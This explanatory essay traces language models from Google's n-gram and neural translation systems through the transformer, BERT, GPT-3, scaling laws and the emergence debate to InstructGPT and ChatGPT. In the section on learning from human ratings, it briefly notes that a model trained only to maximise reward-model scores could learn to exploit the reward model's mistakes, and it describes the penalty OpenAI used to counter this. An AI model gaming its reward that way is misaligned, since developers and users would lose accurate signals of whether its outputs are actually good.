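*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes Google models trained on up to 2 trillion tokens of text, about a seventh of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 seventeen years later. Google's models were very large tables of counts and contained no neural network.

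An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the n - 1 words before it. Jurafsky and Martin take an example from an old dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley. In 9,332 sentences, users wrote "i" 2,533 times and followed it with "want" 827 times. The model therefore gives the probability of "want" after "i" as 827/2,533, or about 0.33.

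Longer sequences give the model more context, but each one appears less often in the data. The restaurant questions contain 1,446 different words, which could form about 2 million pairs and 3 billion triples. Most sensible triples never occur in the 9,332 sentences, so simple counting would give them a probability of zero.

Google's remedy was to back off to a shorter sequence:

- If the full sequence occurs in the training text, its score is its count divided by the count of the same sequence without the last word.
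- If it doesn't occur, the program drops the first word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies that score by 0.4.

If the model has to score "food" after "want english", and nobody ever typed "want english food", it uses how often "food" follows "english" instead. In the restaurant data that is half the time, so the score is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If "english food" were missing too, the score would be 0.4 × 0.4 × the share of all words that are "food".

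Brants and colleagues called this "Stupid Backoff". The scores for all possible next words no longer add up to 1, so they aren't true probabilities. They still work for translation, because a translation program only has to rank candidate sentences, but an ad auction could not safely use them to set prices. Training took little computation, and with enough text the method came close to the quality of a more careful standard one.

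In a patent application with the same title, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) describe how a translation system uses these scores. To translate a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor comes from the language model, which can be fit to English text alone. The second comes from a translation model, which developers fit to texts that exist in both languages, such as United Nations proceedings. For "une maison blanche", suppose the translation model rates "a white house" and "a house white" equally, because the words match equally well. If the language model gives "a white house" a probability of one in a million and "a house white" one in a billion, "a white house" scores a thousand times higher overall.

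The language model could only choose among candidates that the rest of the system proposed. *Distributed Language Models* (Brants and Xu, 2009) lists speech recognition, spelling correction and optical character recognition as other applications for a model in this role. It also reports that each doubling of the training text improved translation by nearly the same amount, even at 2 trillion tokens. This favored a company with a copy of the web, although ten such improvements would require 1,024 times as much text.

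N-gram models can only match identical words, a weakness that more text cannot fix. A thousand examples of "red wheelbarrow" do not improve such a model's predictions about "crimson wheelbarrow". Neural networks can apply what they learn from one phrase to the other because they give words with similar uses similar embeddings.

### Neural translation

In 2016 Google began replacing its phrase-based system, which translated short runs of words and fitted them together, with a neural network trained on pairs of whole sentences. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the design. An encoder turns each token of the source sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder writes the translation one token at a time. At each step the decoder gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, based on the source sentence and the translation so far.

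Google trained its translation network to maximise the total log probability of human translations, which is the same as minimising log loss. An LLM has the same objective, but without a separate source sentence. Google's network also split rare words into pieces, much as LLMs do, so "feud" became "fe" and "ud".

#### Attention

Early neural translation systems encoded the whole source sentence as one list of numbers, which worked poorly for long sentences. Attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced in 2014, lets the system draw on different source words for each word it produces. A small network scores each source word by its relevance to the next word of the translation. The system then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the same formula that turned YouTube's video scores into probabilities.

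Suppose the program is translating "the white house" into French and has just written "la". The next word should be "maison", so "house" is the most relevant source word. If the scores are 0 for "the", 1 for "white" and 3 for "house", the weights are about 4%, 11% and 84%. The decoder receives the average of the three words' lists, weighted by these percentages. Training adjusts the scoring network along with everything else, without anyone labelling which words correspond.

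#### Choosing a translation

Picking the most probable token at every step can produce a poor translation overall, so Google's program kept several partial translations and extended the best ones, a method called beam search. This favoured short translations, because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Four words with a probability of 0.5 each have a combined probability of 0.06, while eight words with 0.6 each have only 0.02. Google corrected the scores for length. It also penalised translations in which some source words had received little attention, since the program had probably skipped those words.

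These two corrections raised the score on one English-to-French test from 30.3 to 31.4 BLEU. BLEU, the field's usual automatic measure, compares short runs of words in the output with those in a human translation.

Google also tried using reinforcement learning to reward the network for translations that scored well. With eight networks combined, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44 on a scale of 0 to 6. Wu and colleagues left this stage out of their production tests. Chatbot developers later used a similar second training stage, with rewards based on human preferences.

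#### What it took to run

The public English-to-French data contained 36 million sentence pairs, and training a basic model on them took about six days on 96 graphics processors. Google's own collections were 100 to 1,000 times larger. Running the trained model was also slow. A machine with 88 processor threads took 22 minutes to translate 6,003 test sentences, and Google cut this to about six minutes by adding a chip it had designed for neural networks.

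#### The human ratings

Wu and colleagues had people fluent in both languages rate translations of 500 sentences per language pair, taken from Wikipedia and news sites:

| Translation | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
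| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

Google summarised these results as a 60% reduction in translation errors. The figure is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed, not a count of errors. A large share can therefore reflect a small improvement. From French to English, the new system closed 83% of the gap by gaining only 0.3 points, because the gap was small to begin with. The test also used isolated and fairly simple sentences, and Wu and colleagues left longer passages for later work.

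### The transformer

Google's 2016 network still processed a sentence one word at a time. A layer had to finish with the nineteenth word before it could start on the twentieth, which wasted hardware that can do thousands of calculations at once. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed this restriction in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their design, the transformer, uses attention within a sentence as well as between a sentence and its translation, so it can process all the words together during training.

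Take the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired." A French translator has to know what "it" refers to, because the animal is masculine and the street is feminine. In a transformer, each word gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The score of one word for another is

score = (query of the first word · key of the second word) / √d

where d is the length of the lists and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose the lists have four numbers, the query for "it" is (2, 0, 1, 1), the key for "animal" is (3, 1, 1, 1) and the key for "street" is (1, 2, 1, 1). The products are 8 and 4, and dividing by √4 gives scores of 4 and 2. If these were the only two words, "animal" would get a weight of 88% and "street" 12%. The layer then averages the words' values with these weights to produce a new description of "it", now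 mostly shaped by the animal.

A real transformer does this many times in parallel and stacks the results in layers. It also adds a code for each word's position, since a weighted average would otherwise not depend on word order.

The first transformers were machine translation systems. On the standard English-to-German test, the larger version scored 28.4 BLEU, compared with 24.6 for a single copy of Google's 2016 network. On English to French, it scored 41.8, compared with 39.9. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that it took about as much compute to train as Google's network for German and about a sixth as much for French. Most LLMs keep only the decoder half of this design and process the request and the answer as one continuous text.

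In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (CRS, 2025), the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes attention as a form of smoothing that determines when a model treats different-looking contexts as similar. On this view, attention and back-off both solve the problem of predicting the next word in a context that never occurred in the training text. Attention is a huge improvement on what language models already did, because it learns which words matter, while back-off always drops the earliest word, however important it is.

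### Suggested replies and sentences in Gmail

In November 2015 Google added Smart Reply to Inbox, its alternative Gmail app. The feature offered three short answers to an incoming email, such as "Sounds good!" or "I can't make it." Anjuli Kannan and colleagues reported in 2016 that people used it for about 10% of the replies they sent from the mobile app.

Smart Reply used an encoder and decoder much like the translator's, but it took an incoming email as input and produced a reply instead of a translation. On its own, this kind of network writes poor replies. Google's researchers found that an early prototype tended to suggest "I love you" in response to almost anything, because the phrase is common in email and rarely looks out of place.

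The finished product therefore tightly limited what the network could do. A separate model first decided whether an email suited a short reply, and let through about 11% of messages. The main network then scored replies from a fixed list that Google had prepared, rather than composing its own. Other rules removed near-duplicates and included a negative reply when two suggestions were positive. Most of this engineering would have been useless for any other task.

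Smart Compose, which followed in Gmail in 2018, did write new text. As someone typed, it predicted the rest of the sentence from the words so far, the subject line and any earlier message. The person could accept the suggestion with a keystroke or keep typing. Because a suggestion is useless once the person has typed the words, the engineers required a response within 60 milliseconds for 90% of requests.

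Google also limited what Smart Compose could suggest. Reuters reported in 2018 that when a Google researcher typed that he was meeting an investor the following week, the feature suggested "Do you want to meet him?", assuming the investor was a man. Google tried several ways of correcting the bias, then blocked gendered pronouns. At the time of the report, Smart Compose was assisting with 11% of messages sent from Gmail's website.

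Smart Compose, like ChatGPT, generated text by repeatedly estimating the next token and adding it. But it only continued the user's own sentence for a few words, and users had no way to give it a request.

### BERT in Google Search

BERT, which Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google released in 2018, is a transformer trained to predict a hidden 15% of the tokens in a passage from the words on both sides. It differs slightly from a language model in the strict sense, which predicts each word only from the text before it, and is much less suitable for writing. Its largest version had 340 million parameters and trained on about 3.3 billion words, roughly a six-hundredth of the text used to train Google's largest n-gram models eleven years earlier.

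After this general training, a developer adds one small layer and trains the model further on labelled examples for a particular task. Devlin and colleagues used this method to set records on eleven language tasks, and could repeat any of the additional training runs in about an hour on one of Google's cloud machines. Developers no longer had to train a model from scratch for each task, though they still needed labelled data and a separate trained copy for each one.

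Google announced in October 2019 that it was using BERT to help rank search results, which would affect one in ten English searches in the United States. Its example was the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The old system had returned pages for Americans visiting Brazil because it gave too little weight to the word "to". A year later Google was using BERT for almost every English search.

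In Google Search, BERT produced scores that helped rank the results, as a click model does, but it generated none of the text that users read. Google turned it on for all users at once.

### How far ahead of the trend was neural translation?

When Google extended its neural translator to eight languages in November 2016, it said the service had improved more in a single leap than in the previous ten years. Taken literally, this meets AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity. The claim is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it, because Google did not publish ten years of scores with the announcement and there are no earlier human ratings to compare with those from 2016.

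Progress looks smoother in the published research. On the English-to-French test, Wu and colleagues list a phrase-based system at 37.0 BLEU and an earlier single neural model at 39.2. Google's own network scored 38.95, or 39.92 after reinforcement learning. Its lead was larger for English to German, at about four points over the earlier results they list, but a few systems chosen for comparison can't establish a trend.

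Google Translate improved suddenly, although the research behind it had progressed gradually. Neural translators had been catching up with phrase-based ones for several years, but according to Wu and colleagues they were still worse on very large datasets, slow to run and prone to leaving words out. Google kept the phrase-based method until it had solved these problems. By the time it switched, the neural method was well ahead, so users got several years of research at once. A sudden change in a product is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in what researchers can do.

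The transformer is a somewhat better candidate for a jump in the research itself. On English-to-German translation, a phrase-based system scored 20.7 in 2014 and Google's network scored 24.6 in September 2016, a rise of about 1.7 points a year. The transformer scored 28.4 nine months later, which put it about a year and a half ahead of the trend by AI Impacts' formula. Counting the best models published in between would shrink that lead, and two earlier points are too few to establish a reliable trend. Still, the transformer achieved its gain without a larger computing budget, which suggests a better method.

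BLEU is also a somewhat unreliable measure, because Google's experiment with reinforcement learning had shown that scores could rise by almost a full point without human readers finding the translations any better. None of these figures can show whether translation kept improving at a faster rate after 2017.

### What the models could not yet do

By 2019, Google had trained models to predict the next token, built the transformer and run language models at very large scale, which covers much of what people associate with LLMs. This fits Paul Christiano's expectation that weaker versions of an important technology will already be economically useful before stronger ones arrive. Unlike click models, Translate was also something people chose to use, and Google counted more than 500 million users in 2016.

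Google's engineers decided what each of these systems was for, collected examples of the task, and built the filters that restricted its output. Users could not change the task by asking, so they could not get a poem from Smart Compose or a summary from Translate.

In late 2016, Melvin Johnson and colleagues at Google trained a single network to translate between several language pairs, using a token at the start of each input to name the target language. The network could then translate from Portuguese to Spanish, although its training data paired each of those languages only with English. The token came close to a written instruction, but it could only select the target language. Users could later give GPT-3 instructions in ordinary words, for tasks that its developers had not trained it on separately.

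Farrell and Shalizi remark in *AI as Social Technology* that within a few years LLMs went from a technical improvement in machine translation to what their promoters saw as "the royal road to AGI". They are sceptical of the promoters' view. The origin in translation is good evidence for continuity in the method, but it also makes the change in use harder to dismiss, because Google already had the architecture, the text and the users, and its products still did one job each.

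## GPT-3: one model for many tasks

In May 2020 the American company OpenAI described GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters. It generated text the same way as Gmail's Smart Compose, but unlike the systems in the earlier cases, it could take on a new task that a user described in ordinary words.

### A task in the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, call this in-context learning. The user writes a prompt and the model continues it. A zero-shot prompt only states the task:

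```
Translate English to French.
cheese =
```

A few-shot prompt adds some solved examples:

```
Translate English to French.
bread = pain
window = fenêtre
red apple = pomme rouge
cheese =
```

In text that begins like this, the next word is very probably "fromage", so a good enough language model will write it. Nothing in the program is specific to translation. If the user replaces these lines with film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", the same model classifies reviews.

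BERT needed further training for each new task, typically on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 could instead be given examples in its prompt, which affect only the text that follows them and don't change the model's parameters. A prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples.

Brown and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. It had plenty of French to recognise, because about 7% of the words in its training text were not English. In a test that looks more like learning, the researchers put random punctuation marks and spaces between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original. GPT-3 got 8% right from an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. The training text probably contained few strings like these, although the researchers could not be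 certain.

### Strong and weak results

OpenAI trained eight models of the same design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. It tested them on more than two dozen existing datasets and some new tasks. The table compares the largest model's results with the best earlier ones, most of which came from systems trained for the task being tested.

| Task | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
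|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 25.2 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Questions from Google users (Natural Questions) | 14.6% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| High-school reading exams (RACE-h) | 45.5% | 46.8% | 90.0% |

The trivia result is impressive because the earlier best system could look up answers in 21 million documents, while GPT-3 could use only its parameters. The French-to-English result is less impressive because Brown and colleagues doubted that 35.0 was the best earlier score. Translating from English to French, GPT-3 scored below the 37.0 of the phrase-based system that Google's researchers used for comparison in 2016. BLEU scores from different teams are not exactly comparable, but GPT-3 clearly did not improve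 on earlier systems at translating into French.

GPT-3 was also weak at comparing two pieces of text. On Word in Context, a test that involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 got 49.4% right, no better than guessing, and rewording the prompt did not help. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, it averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT scored 69.0 after training on 125,000 examples, and the best specialised system scored 89.0.

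Someone who needed the best translator or document classifier in 2020 would therefore not have chosen GPT-3. Its advantage was that one model could do all these jobs tolerably well, including those too small to justify collecting thousands of examples.

GPT-3 also wrote convincing prose. The researchers asked about 80 Americans to distinguish short news articles by GPT-3 from articles by people. The participants were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 86% for articles from a deliberately bad model.

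OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues estimated that the effect was small for most datasets, and they marked or left out the results they trusted least.

### Compared with GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had nearly the same design as GPT-3 but less than a hundredth as many parameters, at 1.5 billion. Its developers had already tried giving it tasks through the prompt, but the results were too poor for most practical uses. It answered 4% of the questions in the Natural Questions benchmark correctly, while GPT-3 answered 14.6% without examples. On conversational questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 and GPT-3 scored 81.5. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes the ability to do new tasks with few or no examples as "mostly absent" in GPT-2.

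In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky had the impression that many abilities had "clicked" between these two models. OpenAI's models of intermediate size provide a better test of this than comparing those two alone. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose fairly steadily with size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples. On LAMBADA, adding examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10. So the larger models made better use of the prompt, but average accuracy did not jump suddenly.

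Two other large language models had recently set records on LAMBADA, so it also allows a rough version of the years-of-progress test from AI Impacts. Nvidia's model scored about 66.5% in September 2019, and a Microsoft model with twice as many parameters scored 68.0% in February 2020. That is 1.5 points in five months, or 3.6 points a year. GPT-3's zero-shot score, published about three months later, was 8.2 points higher, or about two years ahead of the trend. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 was almost five years ahead.

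Both figures fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and a trend based on two close data points is unreliable. The few-shot figure is also partly due to the format, because the examples show that LAMBADA requires exactly one word, which a language model normally has no way to infer.

GPT-3's size explains part of the lead. It had ten times as many parameters as Microsoft's model, or a little over three doublings. If each doubling added 1.5 points, GPT-3 would have gained about 5 points rather than the 8 it did gain. Some researchers had taken the small improvement from Nvidia's model to Microsoft's as a sign that it was no longer worth making models bigger, and GPT-3 was strong evidence against that view.

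### The smooth fall in loss

OpenAI had reason to expect that a larger model would predict text better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained many transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the log loss followed a simple formula:

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only store the vocabulary and word positions. The loss is therefore proportional to N^-0.076, and doubling the parameters multiplies it by 0.95. Going from 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters multiplies it by

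(175 / 1.5)^-0.076 ≈ 0.70

which is a fall of about 30%, from 2.30 to 1.60. Equivalently, the typical probability that the model gives to the actual next token doubles from about 10% to 20%. (This is the geometric mean, the kind of average that corresponds to log loss.)

The formula assumes ample data and training that continues until the model stops improving, so the 30% is an idealised figure. Brown and colleagues compared the two real models on Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text, where GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and GPT-3 had 20.5. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss per word fell from 3.58 to 3.02, or about 16%. GPT-2's score is the only earlier one in this comparison, and the ten-year test needs more than one.

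Kaplan and colleagues found a similar law for training compute. When OpenAI trained the GPT-3 models, this trend continued over a further hundredfold increase in compute with only a slight departure. GPT-3's loss was therefore about what someone who knew the trend would have predicted from its training compute.

Progress could still have been uneven over time, because these laws relate loss to size and compute rather than to time. OpenAI went from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion in about 15 months, so several years' worth of improvement could arrive at once if other developers were increasing their budgets more slowly. Under the fifth criterion for these cases, that would count as a change in the budget.

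#### A correction to the scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues also used their results to advise developers on how to allocate more compute. For 100 times as much compute, their formula gives a model about 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should each grow tenfold for the same increase in compute.

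The earlier study had reached a different answer partly because it gradually lowered the learning rate on the same schedule for every model, however long the training. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their length. Most of its models were also much smaller.

Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the original law with one that includes the number of training tokens, D:

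L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The terms with N and D shrink as the model and its data grow. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict every next word. The researchers estimated the constants from their training runs.

To test the new advice, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model from their laboratory, DeepMind. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. By the new estimate, a model of GPT-3's size should have trained on at least 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as GPT-3 did.

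The correction changed the best way to train a model, but the loss still fell smoothly. Exam scores were harder to predict. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that figure in March 2022.

### Emergent abilities

A smooth average loss can hide an abrupt change in one ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the test text is a digit in the answer to an addition problem. A model that guesses at random among the ten digits has a loss of 2.30 on those tokens. If it learns to add and its loss on them falls to 0.10, the average over all the text falls by only 0.0002.

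GPT-3's arithmetic appeared to improve abruptly with model size. The full model got 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions right. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit sums only half the time and every harder type of problem less than 10% of the time. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17.

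Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. Performance stays near chance as models grow, then rises sharply. One of their examples is Word in Context, a task GPT-3 failed. Brown and colleagues had suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and 540 billion parameters.

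The threshold for a new ability isn't a fixed number of parameters. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance and the larger GPT-3 did not. Better training data may have been the reason.

#### The measurement reply

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

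| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |

The middle column rises in equal steps, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes that rise look even more sudden. If a model's true success rate is 0.1%, it has an 82% chance of getting every question wrong on a 200-question test.

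Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how close they came to the correct digits. Quanta Magazine reported that larger models got more and more of the digits right, with no sudden jump. The researchers also made abilities appear to emerge in image-recognition networks by scoring the networks more harshly.

Another reason for caution about GPT-3 is that OpenAI trained no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Its graph therefore joins two points more than 13-fold apart in size, and accuracy could have climbed steadily between them.

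Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that log loss on six of their tasks improved even among small models whose accuracy was near chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where models don't have to produce a long answer.

Multiple choice also has a threshold, however. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.33, a model that raises the right answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.36 goes from no credit to full credit on that question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes this to any hidden score that rises steadily with scale, which produces a step when the test reports only whether the score exceeds a threshold. Over a whole test, though, the steps should combine into a gradual rise unless many questions have similar thresholds.

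#### When the whole answer matters

Even if this reply is correct, the jump still matters to users. A ten-digit telephone number with nine correct digits reaches the wrong person. For someone who needs the complete number, a model that succeeds 35% of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 0.1% of the time, even if the accuracy per digit improved slowly. In Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor example, a gradual underlying change also has a large practical effect.

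The reply does weaken the claim that nobody could have seen the change coming. A developer who tracked per-token accuracy could have projected it forward to calculate when whole answers would become reliable. The gain in usefulness would still be sudden, but it would not require a sudden change inside the model.

A smoother score can also be misleading. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives each option. If questions have four options, each correct equally often, a model that always gives the first option 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model appears to do better, although neither has learned anything about the questions.

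The same paper finds that some abilities appear only once a model's training loss falls below a certain level, and that this threshold remains even when the abilities are measured with continuous scores. If so, a model can gain an ability suddenly while its loss falls smoothly.

#### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since looked for abrupt changes that don't depend on a pass mark. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval puzzle that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. The full GPT-3 had 96 layers and the 13-billion-parameter version had 40, so such a threshold could lie between them. But the puzzle is artificial, and it does not show that three-digit addition has a threshold like this.

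*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports another kind of break. Its researchers repeatedly trained models to add numbers, changing only the random starting conditions, then tested them on longer sums. The results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly, even when the researchers measured them by the loss on the worst token, a measure with no threshold. Developers can usually train their largest model only once. If that run falls in the better cluster, an increase in the chance of landing there will look like a jump in ability.

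*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in training. This is good evidence that a network can reorganise itself suddenly, but weaker evidence about GPT-3, because a change during one model's training is different from a gap between two finished models of different sizes.

Reviewers still disagree about emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the claim that it "evaporates" under a better metric, citing jumps that remain in modular arithmetic and some translation tasks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a proposal by Sheng Lu and colleagues that the supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. On that view, many tasks improved together because the models became better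 at using prompts, without a separate leap in each task.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that particular abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, but that researchers disagree about how unpredictable they are. It gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. The jump in performance was real, but it came from a change in the prompt, not a larger model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases, and that it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

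The evidence for a sudden internal change in GPT-3 is weak, because the arithmetic results come from all-or-nothing scores on models spaced far apart in size, and average performance rose smoothly. The evidence for a difference in kind from earlier systems is much stronger. Even if the ability to use prompts grew gradually from GPT-2 onwards, by 2020 one trained model could do many jobs that had previously needed separate models.

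### A general model with few users

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's code or parameters. From June 2020 it sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's program send a prompt to OpenAI's computers and receive the continuation. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) notes that this raised doubts about whether researchers could access the model and reproduce results.

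Until November 2021, developers had to join a waiting list to use GPT-3. In March 2021 OpenAI said that more than 300 applications used the model, including tools for summarising customer feedback and searching websites, and that it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. That was heavy use for a nine-month-old service, but Google Translate was already handling over 100 billion words a day in 2016.

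The best-known product built on this technology was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. It used Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code. GitHub opened a preview in June 2021 and began charging $10 a month a year later. By then, 1.2 million developers had used the preview, by GitHub's count. In 2022, Wei and colleagues named Copilot and the API as their examples of large language models in real-world use.

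Like Smart Compose, Copilot continued what the user was writing, and its makers had chosen its task in advance. Many of the other applications also hid the prompt behind a form or a button, so their users could access only one or two of the model's many functions.

In mid-2020, GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer trivia questions, but most people had no contact with it for more than two years. Adoption lagged behind capability, as it had with credit scoring in the 1960s. OpenAI restricted access and reviewed many applications before they could launch, so low use does not prove that demand was low.

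The model was also awkward to use. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. It reliably wrote articles only after they put three complete articles in the prompt. Ordinary users could have the same problem when they typed a request, because GPT-3 had not yet undergone instruction tuning.

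## ChatGPT and the speed of adoption

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, two and a half years after it described GPT-3. GPT-3 had been a service for software developers. The changes that mattered to ordinary users were that OpenAI had trained the model to follow requests, put it behind a chat window and made it free. By late 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT every week.

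### Learning from human ratings

GPT-3 tended to continue a request instead of carrying it out. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI corrected this. Their models, called InstructGPT, had the same design as GPT-3 but went through three further steps of training, with about 40 contractors supplying the human judgements:

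1. The contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some of their own. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these examples with the usual log loss.
2. The contractors ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train another network, the reward model, to predict which response a contractor would prefer.
3. The language model wrote responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then made high-scoring responses more likely.

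The reward model does much the same job as a click model, because it estimates the probability of a human choice. It gives each response a score, r, and the predicted probability that a contractor prefers response A to response B is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-(r_A - r_B)))

This is the formula from Google's 2013 click model, with the difference between two scores in place of the sum of the weights. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.9, the model predicts a 75% chance that a contractor will prefer A. Its log loss is 0.29 if the contractor prefers A and 1.39 if not.

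A language model trained only to maximize the score could learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model. OpenAI therefore subtracted from the score a penalty that grew as the model's probabilities moved away from those it had after step 1. Tuning also made the model worse at some standard tests, including French-to-English translation. OpenAI largely fixed this by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

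Contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where a response should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

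Contractors who had provided no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those whose ratings had trained it. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 could often do a task if somebody worded the prompt carefully enough, so the result for the small model doesn't mean that it knew more than GPT-3. Instruction tuning mainly made such abilities easier to reach. Tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computation that GPT-3 had needed, so the gain came from the method rather than from more computation.

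Customers used about 46% of their prompts to request new text, 12% to ask open questions and 11% to ask for ideas, but only 3.5% to have the model classify something. OpenAI also tuned versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of research tasks instead. Contractors preferred those versions to the model from step 1 less than a third of the time, while they preferred InstructGPT to the same model 73% of the time. Standard tests of language models were therefore a poor guide to what would make one popular.

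### A chat window and no bill

Instruction tuning alone did not create a mass product. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its API in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, but it remained a tool for developers. ChatGPT used nearly the same training method on a newer model, GPT-3.5, with conversations added to the training examples. It sent the earlier messages back to the model with each new one, so a user could ask for a shorter version of an answer or point out a mistake. People could use it for free without writing code.

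Nobody released an untuned GPT-3 in a free chat window, so we can't say how much each change contributed. The order of events suggests ease of use mattered a great deal. GitHub Copilot took a year to attract 1.2 million developers, while OpenAI announced a million ChatGPT users after five days.

### Where "100 million in two months" comes from

The most famous figure about ChatGPT, 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). The analysts cited Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic, which put the average at about 13 million unique visitors a day that month, more than double the level in December.

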